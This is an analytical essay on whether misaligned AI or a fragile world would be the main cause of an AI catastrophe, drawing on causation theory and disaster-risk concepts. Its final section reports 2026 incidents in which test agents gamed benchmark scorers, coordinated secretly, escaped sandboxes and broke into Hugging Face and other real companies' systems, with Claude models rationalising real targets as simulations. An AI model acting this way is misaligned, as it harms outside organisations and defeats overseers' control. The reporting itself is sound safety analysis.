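# Misaligned AI or a Fragile World: Which Is the Primary Cause of Catastrophe, and How to Address Both

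## The question, its terms and a running example

Researchers who study how artificial intelligence (AI) could lead to a catastrophe often describe dangers that are older than AI. An AI system might start a pandemic or a nuclear war, or shut down power grids and payment systems by cyberattack. States, terrorist groups and accidents could do the same without AI. Suppose an AI pursuing unintended goals started a pandemic that killed billions of people. Did the AI cause the disaster, or did the world's inability to stop pandemics?

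The comparison between AI and these older dangers became prominent on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*. The one-sentence statement calls for reducing the risk of human extinction from AI to be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear ...". The signatories listed in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Professors who study pandemics and nuclear technology also signed.

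The sentence treats AI as a matter of similar urgency to pandemics and nuclear war. The headline of the press release went further and compared the size of the risk, putting it "on Scale with Nuclear War". The sentence does not settle whether the three dangers are separate or whether AI would do its damage through the other two. People who have thought about that connection tend towards one of three positions. Those who hold the fragility view think the underlying problem is a world that cannot stop a pandemic or survive a false alarm, and that a misaligned AI is only one of many things that could expose this weakness. Others think a misaligned AI is a separate danger that would remain even if society repaired its known weaknesses. A third group thinks both causes matter and that a sensible policy addresses both.

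Vermeer sums up the fragility view in the remark that "we humans don't need AI's help to destroy ourselves", and recommends fewer nuclear weapons and better pandemic surveillance whatever the source of the threat. Vermeer also supports research on AI safety, so the two positions overlap in practice. In a related but more theoretical argument, the vulnerable world hypothesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that some technologies would devastate any civilisation that lacks unusually strong means of restraint.

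### What makes an AI misaligned

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend and would not accept. In a small example, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a computer game, and during training the coin was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned to head for that location rather than to collect the coin.

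That agent is not malicious, and the definition does not require malice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that catastrophic risk from AI needs neither consciousness nor hostility, since a badly specified objective can produce dangerous behaviour by itself. The definition also leaves out some dangerous uses of AI. If a terrorist group asks a system for help with an attack and gets it, the system is the group's tool and has done what its user wanted.

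### Terms for the parts of a disaster

People who plan for floods and earthquakes already have a vocabulary for separating what starts a disaster from what makes it worse. The United Nations has a standard glossary, drafted by an expert working group of its member states, and UNDRR's *Definition* (2017) of vulnerability, from the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, gives 2 February 2017 as the date on which the General Assembly adopted the group's report. In the glossary, disaster risk depends on four things:

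- the hazard, a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, damage or disruption;
- exposure, meaning the people, buildings and other assets in the places where the hazard can strike;
- vulnerability, the physical, social, economic and environmental conditions that make a community more susceptible to harm;
- capacity, the strengths and resources with which a community manages the risk.

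*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) applies much of this scheme to AI and condenses it into an equation, Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability. The equation is notional, and the multiplication sign means only that the factors interact. In driving, for example, a driver who slows down reduces the hazard, one who chooses safer roads reduces exposure, and one who wears a seat belt reduces vulnerability. A longer version divides the product by the ability to cope, which would include a good ambulance service.

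The word "hazard" is the weak point of this vocabulary for the question about AI. The United Nations definition excludes armed conflict, so a pathogen that escapes from a laboratory and nuclear radiation from an industrial accident are both hazards, but nuclear war is not. The word also doesn't distinguish the thing that does the harm from whoever releases it. No one releases an earthquake, but the same pathogen could be released by a government, a careless laboratory or an AI, and the dispute is about how much it matters which of them did.

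Two narrower terms, initiator and route, are more useful. The initiator is whoever or whatever starts a catastrophe: a misaligned AI, a state, a terrorist group, an accident or nature. The route is the means by which the initiator causes harm, such as a pandemic, a nuclear war or a cyberattack. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* uses the related term "threat" for a hazard with intent to exploit a vulnerability. A state planning an attack is both an initiator and a threat, but a laboratory accident is only an initiator.

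Vulnerability, in a sense close to the UN's, is a weakness in society that lets an initiating event grow into a catastrophe. Liu, Lauta and Maas, in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, distinguish hazards, which they treat as external sources of peril, from vulnerabilities, which lie within human systems. In practice, vulnerability is hard to separate from a lack of capacity. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose ways to measure how well a country could withstand harm from advanced AI. For a biological attack, they would count population health and everyday hospital capacity under vulnerability, and emergency plans and medical stockpiles under "coping capacity". They considered a cleaner definition of vulnerability, the harm that would follow if society made no meaningful response, but dropped it as too hard to apply. The overlap matters less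 for a question about causes, because an empty stockpile and an overstretched hospital can each let an outbreak grow.

Another use of "vulnerability" is more likely to mislead. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes a "state of vulnerability" in which a sufficiently capable AI has, or could get, enough access, resources and permissions to escape human control. Society is then a powder keg, and misalignment or a malfunction is the spark. That image fits the fragility view well, but the vulnerability here lies largely in what people have let AI systems access, so a country with excellent hospitals and ample vaccine stocks could still be in this state.

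Exposure needs less attention here than it gets in flood planning. Moving people uphill helps protect them from a flood, but a highly contagious disease could reach almost everyone outside a few isolated communities, so there is no comparable place to move people to.

The two kinds of remedy are resilience and prevention. Resilience, in a shortened version of the UN's definition, is society's capacity to block, absorb and recover from a shock, whatever started it. Prevention, in this debate, means work that makes an initiator less likely to exist or to act, mostly by stopping anyone from building or deploying a misaligned AI. The UN uses the word more broadly, for any measure that avoids disaster risk, including flood embankments and immunisation. The narrower meaning is needed to distinguish stopping a dangerous AI from hardening the world against it, and it places vaccines under resilience.

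### Catastrophe, extinction and disempowerment

The possible outcomes also need separate names, because an argument that succeeds for one can fail for another. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as the risk of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order. Extinction is the death of every human being. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a catastrophe could kill billions without causing extinction. Anyone who argues that a catastrophe would cause extinction has to explain what would kill the survivors, who would be scattered across the globe and would depend to varying degrees on the systems that had failed.

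Disempowerment is the permanent loss of human control over the future, whether or not people survive. It can happen without a disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gradual version, in which people and institutions hand one decision after another to automated systems because the systems perform better. Each step may be reasonable. Even extensive delegation counts as disempowerment only if people lose their influence and have no realistic way to regain it.

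A collapse from which the survivors can never rebuild falls between catastrophe and extinction. Death tolls alone cannot identify such a collapse, since two disasters with similar losses may leave very different amounts of knowledge and organisation behind. Writers often group irreversible collapse, extinction and permanent disempowerment together as "existential" outcomes, meaning those that destroy humanity's long-term potential. In the 2023 statement, "extinction" applies only to AI, while pandemics and nuclear war appear as "societal-scale risks". The opening question describes a catastrophe with billions of dead and does not specify whether anything worse would follow.

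### Two cases

In the pathogen case, a misaligned AI causes the release of a dangerous pathogen. Health authorities notice the outbreak late, vaccines and protective equipment run short, and billions of people die. A state could have released the same pathogen as a weapon, or a laboratory could have released it by accident, and the outbreak might have run the same course.

In the false-warning case, a nuclear-armed state keeps some of its missiles ready to launch within minutes of an order. A misaligned AI produces a false warning of an incoming attack. The country's leaders have almost no time to check it. They believe it and launch, and the other side retaliates. A faulty sensor or an operator's mistake could have produced the same alarm. The initiator is a misaligned AI if the system issues the warning in pursuit of a goal its makers did not intend, and an accident if a software fault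 garbles the data.

| | Pathogen case | False-warning case |
|---|---|---|
| Initiator | A misaligned AI | A misaligned AI |
| Who or what else could have started it | A state, a terrorist group, a laboratory accident | A faulty sensor, a software fault, an operator's mistake |
| Route | Pandemic | Nuclear war |
| Vulnerability | Late detection, too few vaccines and too little protective equipment | Missiles on high alert, minutes in which to decide |
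| Prevention | Keeping the misaligned AI from being built or deployed | Keeping the misaligned AI from being built or deployed, or at least away from warning systems |
| Resilience | Faster detection, larger stockpiles | Lower alert levels, independent checks on warnings |

Taking missiles off high alert counts as resilience under these definitions, though this may sound odd to an arms-control specialist. It gives people time to find out that a warning is false, but does not address the causes of false warnings.

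The cases also differ in how much people have to do for the harm to occur. In the pathogen case, the disease spreads after its release without anyone deciding that it should. In the false-warning case, the AI supplies one piece of false information, and people give the order to use weapons that people built and chose to keep ready. Theories of causation differ on how far a later human decision reduces the responsibility of whatever prompted it, so someone could consistently blame the AI for the pandemic and the alert policy for the war.

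Both cases are simplified in a way that favours the fragility view. In each, the AI acts only once and does something a state or an accident could also have done. Unlike an accident, a capable AI with a goal might try again after a vaccine arrives or a warning turns out to be false. The two sides disagree about how much that possibility should change the answer.

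## What it means to call one cause primary

Someone who calls misaligned AI, or a fragile world, the "primary" cause of a catastrophe may mean that the disaster would not have happened without it, that it contributed most, that it was the unusual element, that it deserves the blame, or that it would have been the easiest thing to change. These meanings can point to different causes of the same event, so two people can agree on every fact of the pathogen case and still disagree about which cause was primary.

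### The but-for test

To decide whether a defendant's act caused a harm, courts in English-speaking countries usually start by asking whether the victim would have suffered the harm without that act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, this "but-for" test is by far the dominant explicit test in criminal law and in the law of compensation for injuries.

In the pathogen case, the AI and the vulnerability both pass the test. Without the release there is no outbreak, and with early detection and enough vaccines the outbreak stays small. Both also pass in the false-warning case. Without the warning the leaders do not launch, and with several hours to check it they would probably find the error. Because both factors pass in each case, the test cannot rank them. It also counts many things as causes that nobody would mention, such as air travel and the invention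 of the computer in the pathogen case. The encyclopedia's example is the defeat of the Spanish Armada, which probably depended on timber in Scotland and on Henry VIII's obesity.

The test is also vague, because anyone who imagines a factor away has to imagine something in its place. Suppose a defendant destroys the life preserver on a tug, and a crewman falls overboard and drowns. To conclude that the crewman would otherwise have lived, a court must assume that someone would have thought of the life preserver and thrown it soon enough and far enough. A vaccine stockpile likewise saves people only if someone distributes it quickly. "Without the vulnerability" could mean that doctors notice the outbreak two weeks earlier, which might not be enough, or that defences are so good that no outbreak ever spreads. "Without the misaligned AI" could mean that nobody built the system, or that a well-behaved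 system took its place and helped to spot the outbreak. A debater can make either factor look decisive by comparing its complete removal with a modest improvement in the other.

### INUS conditions

In *Causes and Conditions*, the philosopher Mackie (1965) asked what investigators could mean when they conclude that a short circuit caused a house fire. The short circuit was not necessary for a fire, since an overturned oil stove could also have started one. It was not sufficient either, because the fire also needed flammable material nearby and no well-placed sprinkler. Mackie answered that the short circuit was an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a condition that was itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient* for the fire. He called such a part an INUS condition, after the initials of those four words.

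In symbols, A is an INUS condition of a result P if "(A and X) or Y" is necessary and sufficient for P, but neither A nor X is sufficient alone. X stands for the other conditions A needs to produce P, and Y for all the other combinations of conditions that would produce it. Someone who says that A caused P on a particular occasion usually also implies that A and X were present and Y was absent.

In the pathogen case, A is the AI's release of the pathogen, X includes the vulnerability, and Y covers the pandemics that other initiators could have started. The release is an INUS condition of the catastrophe. The vulnerability is one too, since late detection and empty stockpiles do not start a pandemic by themselves, but the release would not have killed billions without them. In the false-warning case, the AI's warning, the alert policy and the leaders' decision to launch are each INUS conditions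 of the war.

Mackie's formula does reveal one difference between the AI and the vulnerability. Suppose that only an AI, a state or a laboratory accident could release the pathogen, and that all three would exploit the same weakness. The full condition for the pandemic is then:

(AI release and weakness) or (state release and weakness) or (accidental release and weakness)

The weakness appears in every bracket and the AI in only one, so a pandemic of this kind requires the weakness but not the AI. This states precisely what proponents of the fragility view consider important.

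The result depends on the list being complete and on the choice of outcome. A pathogen that spread despite fast detection and full stockpiles would add a bracket that doesn't include the weakness. High alert may be part of every nuclear war that begins with a hurried response to a false alarm, but a government could also start one deliberately and without hurry. If the outcome is "a catastrophe that a misaligned AI starts", the AI appears in every bracket by definition, while each particular weakness appears in only some of them.

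People also don't always call a factor the cause just because it appears in every bracket. In Mackie's example, every case of yellow fever requires both the virus and a lack of immunity, but people call only the virus the cause.

### How people pick out one condition

John Stuart Mill doubted that anyone has a right to single out one condition as the cause. *Cause and Norm* (Hitchcock and Knobe, 2009) quotes his claim that "The real cause, is the whole of these antecedents". The philosopher David Lewis called singling out one cause "invidious discrimination" and declined to theorise about it. If they are right, searching for a primary cause is a mistake. But people single out causes all the time, and they do so in regular ways.

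Part of the explanation lies in what Mackie calls the causal field, the range of cases within which someone looks for a difference. If someone asks why some human beings get influenza and others don't, one answer is that some of them caught the virus. But if everyone under discussion has already encountered the virus, something else must explain why only some fell ill, perhaps their immunity. Similarly, in the pathogen case, someone may ask why billions died this year and not last year, when the world was just as badly prepared. The difference is that the AI released the pathogen. Someone else may ask why this outbreak killed billions when an earlier outbreak of a similar disease killed a few hundred. The difference may be late detection. Both answers are correct, and they don't conflict.

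The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré looked for the principles people use to single out one cause among many. According to *Causation Outside the Law* (Lipton, 1992), they thought that courts rely on distinctions people already make in everyday judgements. An abnormal event tends to count as a cause, while the normal state of affairs counts as a mere condition, like the oxygen in a burning house. And when a person freely and deliberately does harm, people tend to trace the harm back to that act and no further.

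English and American courts apply a version of the second principle. A later human act can break the causal chain between an earlier act and the harm, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the later actor must be a responsible agent, must act with great culpability and must not be acting on a motive that the earlier party supplied. The leaders in the false-warning case launch because of the warning, so their decision would not clearly break the chain between the harm and whoever produced the warning. In the pathogen case, if a terrorist releases the pathogen after a government has neglected its stockpiles, the terrorist's act would normally break the chain between the neglect and the deaths. These rules were developed to settle the liability of people, and it is unclear whether a misaligned AI could break the chain in the same way. If the AI counts as a responsible agent,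 its act breaks the chain, but if it counts as a faulty machine, its makers and the negligent government could both still count as causes.

Experiments support the principle about abnormality. Hitchcock and Knobe describe a study in which participants read about a receptionist who keeps pens on a desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take the pens, but professors are not. An assistant and a professor each take a pen, none are left, and the receptionist can't write down an important message. On a seven-point scale, participants' agreement that the professor caused the problem averaged 5.2, compared with 2.8 for the assistant. The only relevant difference between the two was that the professor broke a rule.

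"Normal" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. Hitchcock and Knobe think that people combine the two into a single impression of how normal something is, and then consider how things would have gone if the abnormal part had been more normal. The same habit affects judgements about events that have not yet happened, such as an AI catastrophe. *Norms Affect Prospective Causal Judgments*, by Henne, O'Neill and colleagues, reports four experiments in which people watched videos and favoured the factor that violated a norm when they picked the cause of a future outcome.

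In the pathogen case, the two senses of "normal" lead to different judgments. Poor preparation is common and an AI releasing a pathogen is not, so the AI is the abnormal factor if we judge by frequency. A public health specialist who believes that governments have a duty to detect outbreaks early will see their failure to do so as a violation, however common it is. By that standard both factors are abnormal, and which one seems primary depends on which violation seems worse. If attacks by AI systems became routine, people might come to treat them like burglary, as a standing condition that a competent government protects its citizens against. They would then be more likely to blame a disaster on the missing protection, even though AI systems would still cause harm in the same way.

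In the false-warning case, too, people who are used to missiles on high alert will notice the AI's false warning, while those who consider the alert policy reckless will notice the policy, especially if sensors and operators already produce occasional false alarms. A permanent weakness is particularly easy to overlook. Woodward's *What Explains Causal Selection?* cites experiments from 1991 in which people did not regard a factor as a cause if it was always present.

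Woodward also notes that the finding about abnormal factors holds only when the outcome requires both factors, as with the AI and the vulnerability. When either factor would have been enough alone, people tend to favour the more normal one.

### Why interacting causes have no shares

Percentages of responsibility have no meaning for a single event with interacting causes. Attributing 70 per cent of a catastrophe to the AI and 30 per cent to the world's fragility is therefore not a way to avoid choosing a primary cause. The standard illustration is the area of a rectangle. CfEY's *Genetic Nurture* (2021) credits the comparison to the neuroscientist Donald Hebb, who used it against the question of whether nature or nurture matters more for a trait. A rectangle 4 metres long and 3 metres wide has an area of 12 square metres, and reducing either side to zero removes all 12. If a cause's share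 is the amount that vanishes without it, each side has a share of 100 per cent and the total is 200 per cent.

The geneticist Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, explains when it makes sense to divide an outcome into shares among its causes. If two men lay bricks for a wall, anyone can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each has laid. If one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be absurd. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility*, a 1988 paper by the philosopher Elliott Sober, makes a similar point. Two forces on a particle add up, so each makes a definite contribution, but causes that work through each other do not. Deaths from two separate outbreaks are like the bricks laid by two men, so an epidemiologist could divide the total between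 the outbreaks. The release of a pathogen and the lack of a vaccine are like the bricks and the mortar, so the deaths they cause together can't be divided between them.

Comparing many events can make it possible to assign each cause a share of the differences between them. A textbook figure, Macmillan's *A geometric analogy to heritability*, illustrates this with two groups of rectangles, one whose areas differ because of length and one whose areas differ because of width. Similarly, if one pathogen struck twenty countries, most of the differences in death rates might come from how well each country had prepared, whereas if twenty different pathogens struck a single country, most might come from the pathogens. Neither comparison would show how much of one country's death toll was due to its lack of preparation.

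Even a correct estimate of how much each cause contributes to the differences between outcomes is a poor guide to what would help. Lewontin points out that a trait can be entirely heritable in a population, meaning that genes account for all the variation, yet a simple change in the environment could still alter it completely. This is why some inherited disorders of metabolism are treatable. Similarly, if the worst pandemics were found to differ from the mild ones mainly in their pathogens, vaccines could still help.

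*Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for dividing responsibility between two risk factors, each either present or absent, after an outcome has occurred. Such a method can produce shares by adopting a rule for counting the interaction between the factors. Different rules would give different shares, and no one has the data on AI-caused pandemics needed to estimate them.

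Lewontin's paper also distinguishes between finding out which of two *alternative* causes produced a result and analysing causes that *interact*. Investigators of a real pandemic could reasonably ask whether an AI or a laboratory accident started it, and the evidence might favour one. "Was it the AI or the fragile world?" has the same form, but these causes interact, so evidence that the world was badly prepared is not evidence that the AI did less.

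### When another initiator was waiting

A defender of the fragility view might reply that the AI hardly matters, because something else would soon have exploited the same gap. Philosophers call a case overdetermined when more than one sufficient cause is available. In Hitchcock and Knobe's example, an assassin poisons a victim's drink while a backup stands ready to do it if the assassin doesn't. The victim would have died anyway, so the assassin's act fails the but-for test. Yet almost everyone agrees that the assassin caused the death and the backup did not.

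People are unusually firm in judging that when one cause acts before another can, only the first caused the outcome. Woodward reports that in experiments with simulated collisions, participants gave the cause that acted first the highest possible rating and the backup cause zero, however often each kind of event usually occurred. A defendant whose fire burns down a house just before a second fire arrives is also legally liable. By the same reasoning, if an AI released a pathogen a month before a terrorist group would have done so, the AI alone caused that pandemic.

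The waiting group still affects what prevention could have achieved. Mackie discusses two criminals, Smith and Jones, whose boss would have sent others if they had not committed the crime. Smith and Jones caused it, but Mackie allows that the existence of the organisation may be a "deeper cause". Arresting the pair beforehand would have changed only who carried out the crime. In the pathogen case, the deeper cause would be the gap in society's defences.

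The comparison depends on timing and scale. Stopping the AI would have gained little time if another initiator would have struck within a month, but if the next comparable release was fifty years away, there would have been time to build the missing defences. A laboratory accident might release a milder pathogen in a single city, so it would not fully substitute for an AI that had chosen the most dangerous option. False alarms are closer substitutes for one another, whatever produces them. Closing one gap might not prevent a catastrophe either, since a capable AI might look for another.

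### Blame and leverage

Some people who argue about the primary cause want to know who is at fault, while others want to know where an intervention would do the most good. These questions can have different answers. A burglar is to blame for a burglary even if a better lock would have been the cheapest way to prevent it, so we can convict the burglar and still recommend the lock.

In law, a victim's fragility is mostly not an excuse. Under the "thin-skulled man" rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among the settled features of English and American law, a defendant who injures someone with an abnormally weak skull is liable for the full harm, even if a healthy person would have been unhurt. By analogy, a company whose AI released a pathogen could not defend itself by pointing to the state of the hospitals. Those who neglected the hospitals have a partial defence, because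 courts usually do not hold people liable for failing to prevent a harm unless they had a special duty, had taken on the task or had created the danger. A health ministry might fall under the first two exceptions, but an ordinary voter who opposed spending on stockpiles would not.

Some theories link causes to leverage. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi suggested that the party who caused a harm is the one who could have avoided it at the lowest cost. Hitchcock and Knobe reject the emphasis on cost but argue that the concept of a cause is useful because it tends to identify good targets for intervention. For example, a student who failed a test should think about drinking less the night before rather than about weaker gravity. Woodward concludes that people sometimes select causes that are not the best targets. The encyclopedia also notes that whoever causes a harm need not be the one who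 could prevent it at the lowest cost.

Leverage also depends on who is acting, so the best next step differs between actors even though the facts about who caused what are the same. A health ministry can buy vaccines but cannot control a foreign AI company, which can decide not to deploy a system but can do little about the ministry's hospitals. In the false-warning case, a nuclear-armed government may find it easier to give its leaders more time to decide than to ensure that no AI, sensor or operator ever produces a false alarm. If its generals fear a surprise attack, lowering alert levels may be politically impossible, and the government might do better to keep AI out of its warning systems.

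### The claim that no disaster is natural

Researchers who study earthquakes and floods have long put vulnerability first. In a 1976 article in *Nature*, Phil O'Keefe, Ken Westgate and Ben Wisner argued for "taking the naturalness out of natural disasters". They held that a disaster happens where an extreme physical event meets a vulnerable population. They thought planners had paid too much attention to the event and too little to the social and economic conditions that exposed people to it.

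The idea is now close to official doctrine. UNDRR's campaign page *No Natural Disasters* lists hazard, exposure and vulnerability, as the UN glossary does, but describes the disaster as a societal failure. *Unnatural hazards*, an essay on the disaster-research website Radix, goes further: "The disaster is vulnerability; vulnerability is the disaster." It also argues that disease outbreaks result from human inaction, because governments have not properly funded or supported the international rules for containing pathogens before they spread.

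Much of this applies to the pathogen case. A virus infects people indiscriminately, whoever released it, and the death toll then depends on detection, vaccines and hospitals. But the argument for putting vulnerability first depends on a practical premise, stated in PreventionWeb's *Stop writing about Natural Disasters*, that many hazards cannot be prevented but disasters can. No one can stop an earthquake, so the buildings are the only part people are responsible for and can usefully improve. A misaligned AI is different because people build it, and training and deploying it is as much a human choice as letting a stockpile run down.

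An earthquake also shakes strong and weak buildings alike, and reinforcing a school does not make the next earthquake more likely to hit the hospital. An agent with a goal may look for weaknesses, so vulnerability depends partly on what the agent can find. Terrorists and hostile states do the same, so this limit of the earthquake model is not specific to AI. It matters less in the two running cases, where the AI acts only once.

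The Radix essay admits some exceptions to its rule. Gamma-ray bursts and ice ages would be natural disasters, because people can hardly affect or avoid them and can barely reduce the whole planet's vulnerability to them. An AI far more capable than any human defender might also leave people with little ability to reduce their vulnerability by repairing society, but they could still decline to build it. That would reverse the usual argument about earthquakes, which is that people cannot control the event but can reduce their vulnerability to it.

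Some disaster researchers object to the assumption that vulnerability always involves a failure. *Vulnerability, "innocent" disasters and the imperative of cultural understanding* describes some disasters as relatively "innocent" because people live in dangerous places for their livelihoods. Likewise, dense cities and international travel help a pathogen spread, but people value them for good reasons, and a government that keeps them has not necessarily failed anyone.

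### What each meaning implies for action

A government choosing how to reduce the risk of catastrophe needs to know what each measure costs and how much it lowers the risk, and no definition of "primary cause" can supply that information. A government can blame AI companies for the danger and still do best by spending its next billion on vaccines. Likewise, one that believes the world is dangerously fragile can find that stopping a single reckless project costs less than repairing every country's defences. The definitions are still of some use to a planner who keeps this limit in mind.

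| Meaning of "primary cause" | What follows for action | What does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Without it, no disaster | Complete removal of the factor would have stopped this disaster | That removal is feasible, or that a partial improvement would help |
| Part of every sufficient set of conditions | A repair would protect against every initiator that relies on this weakness | That the repair would stop an initiator with another way in |
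| The abnormal factor | People should check which standard someone broke, and whether to restore it | That restoring the standard is the best use of money |
| The largest share | Nothing for a single event; across many events, a clue to why some were worse | How well an intervention would work |
| No other initiator would soon have done the same | Stopping this initiator gains a long period of safety | That the remaining weakness is harmless |
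| The party to blame | Whom to punish, and who should pay compensation | Where the next unit of effort should go |
| The easiest factor to change | Where a particular actor should start | That this actor is at fault, or that others can ignore the remaining factors |

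## Incidents of 2026 in which AI agents misbehaved and defences were weak

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into another company's systems during a security test. An agent here is an AI model that carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a command line. After the disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and found similar incidents. In each incident agents did something nobody had authorised, and weak defences let them succeed. Investigators could read the agents' own records of what they did and why, so these incidents are a better test of the causal distinctions than the invented pathogen and false-warning cases.

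### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was using the ExploitGym benchmark to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent receives a program with a known flaw and must exploit that flaw to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, which should have had no open connection to the internet or to each other, and switched off the safeguards it applies to its products. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

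Two of these investigators work at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had discovered a way to exchange messages and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of the data-processing units in Hugging Face's live systems, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

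The agents were trying to pass their test. Many had tasks that could not be solved in the intended way, and within hours they had worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks. But after reading the research paper on the benchmark, they assumed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. There was no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. Instead, they looked for ways to fool the scorer and hoped to find clues at Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the peak of the attack. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in ready-made solutions or other agents' records. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions.

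Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few limited what they did on ethical grounds and one declined to take part, but the investigators found none that tried to alert a human. This conduct fits the definition of misaligned AI because OpenAI did not want its agents to aim to deceive the scorer and would not have accepted it.

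OpenAI had several chances to intervene. In late May one of its teams noticed an agent using an improvised message board and unauthorised internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. After an outage on 4 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software service. OpenAI closed that gap and resumed the tests on 7 July. The public broadcaster KQED reported that Hugging Face itself detected and shut down the later attack, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

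Accounts differ on who or what was at fault. OpenAI describes a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents, and accepts that its controls needed to be stronger. State officials blame the company. In August the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena over a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards". The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a similar complaint from a coalition of 15 states. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar calls the break-in "more of a containment story than an attacker story".

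The independent investigation cannot settle this disagreement. Its agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and how training had produced the behaviour. The investigators also had to delegate much of their reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

### Testing the causes of the break-in

At least three conditions contributed:

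- the agents' conduct: they looked for ways to cheat and carried on after recognising that the attack was outside their task;
- the test set-up: some tasks were impossible, the sandbox had a way out, and early alerts did not lead anyone to end the tests;
- the security of outside systems: users had left login credentials exposed on the internet, and Hugging Face's own systems had flaws.

All three pass the but-for test, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others. If all the agents had stopped when they found their tasks impossible, they would not have attacked anyone. One agent declining was not enough, since the attack went ahead without it. There is good evidence that the impossible tasks played a role. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22 per cent of the benchmark's 898 tasks, but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI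 estimates that its current monitoring system would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That would have prevented the attack only if the staff had then ended the run, which they had decided against in June.

The agents could not have entered Hugging Face as they did without the exposed credentials and the flaws. But they also used accounts at other services, and on 19 July agents broke into part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, so better security at Hugging Face might have moved the break-in elsewhere. The agents' conduct was necessary for them to break in somewhere, but Hugging Face's weaknesses may not have been. Those weaknesses matter more in explaining how anyone could break into Hugging Face, because a human criminal could have used the same credentials.

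The normality test gives a less even result. Leaked credentials and software flaws are common, whereas OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation, so by frequency the agents' conduct was the abnormal factor. But cheating on a smaller scale is routine. OpenAI says that all current leading language models show "reward hacking", in which a model earns its reward in an unintended way, which makes it harder for the company to argue that it could not have expected trouble. Judged by what ought to happen, the agents broke the rules of their task, users neglected basic security, and OpenAI, if the states are right, failed in its duty to contain a dangerous test. The states also have a practical reason to focus on OpenAI, because a court can order a company, but not an agent, to pay damages or change its practices.

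### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported three incidents on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It later found a fourth, from January 2026, and disclosed it in September. In all four, a Claude model was taking a test built by an outside partner. The model was told to retrieve a flag from a fictional target and that it had no internet access. A misconfiguration had left the internet open, and no prompt specified which systems were off limits.

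- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. In about an hour, 15 outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's live database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data.
- An internal research model broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.
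- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

The outside systems were poorly protected. Anthropic reported in July that the models needed only basic techniques to exploit weaknesses such as poor passwords, and that the two organisations it had been able to contact had not noticed the intrusions. The same three kinds of conditions were therefore present as at Hugging Face, but these agents did not have to break out of anything and did not work together.

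At first Anthropic mainly blamed the set-up, calling the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs the test). The models had repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation, and Anthropic thought they were honestly mistaken. In its September assessment, Anthropic withdrew that judgement, saying it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. It now found that the models had shown biased reasoning, interpreting evidence to justify carrying on, and recklessness, being willing to risk harm to complete a task.

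The strongest evidence of bias concerns Mythos 5. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the responses it had received during the incident, one at a time, and the copies classified 79 per cent of them as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly identified the system as real in about 1 per cent of its steps.

The misconfiguration passed the but-for test in both July and September, as Anthropic still believed that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. But its view of what counted as normal conduct had changed. Such an exercise requires the model to attack a simulated company, but attacking a company that it has good reason to think is real breaks a norm. This conduct fits the definition of misaligned AI less closely than the conduct at OpenAI, because Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task. The fault lay in what the models were prepared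 to do to complete that task. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents independently.

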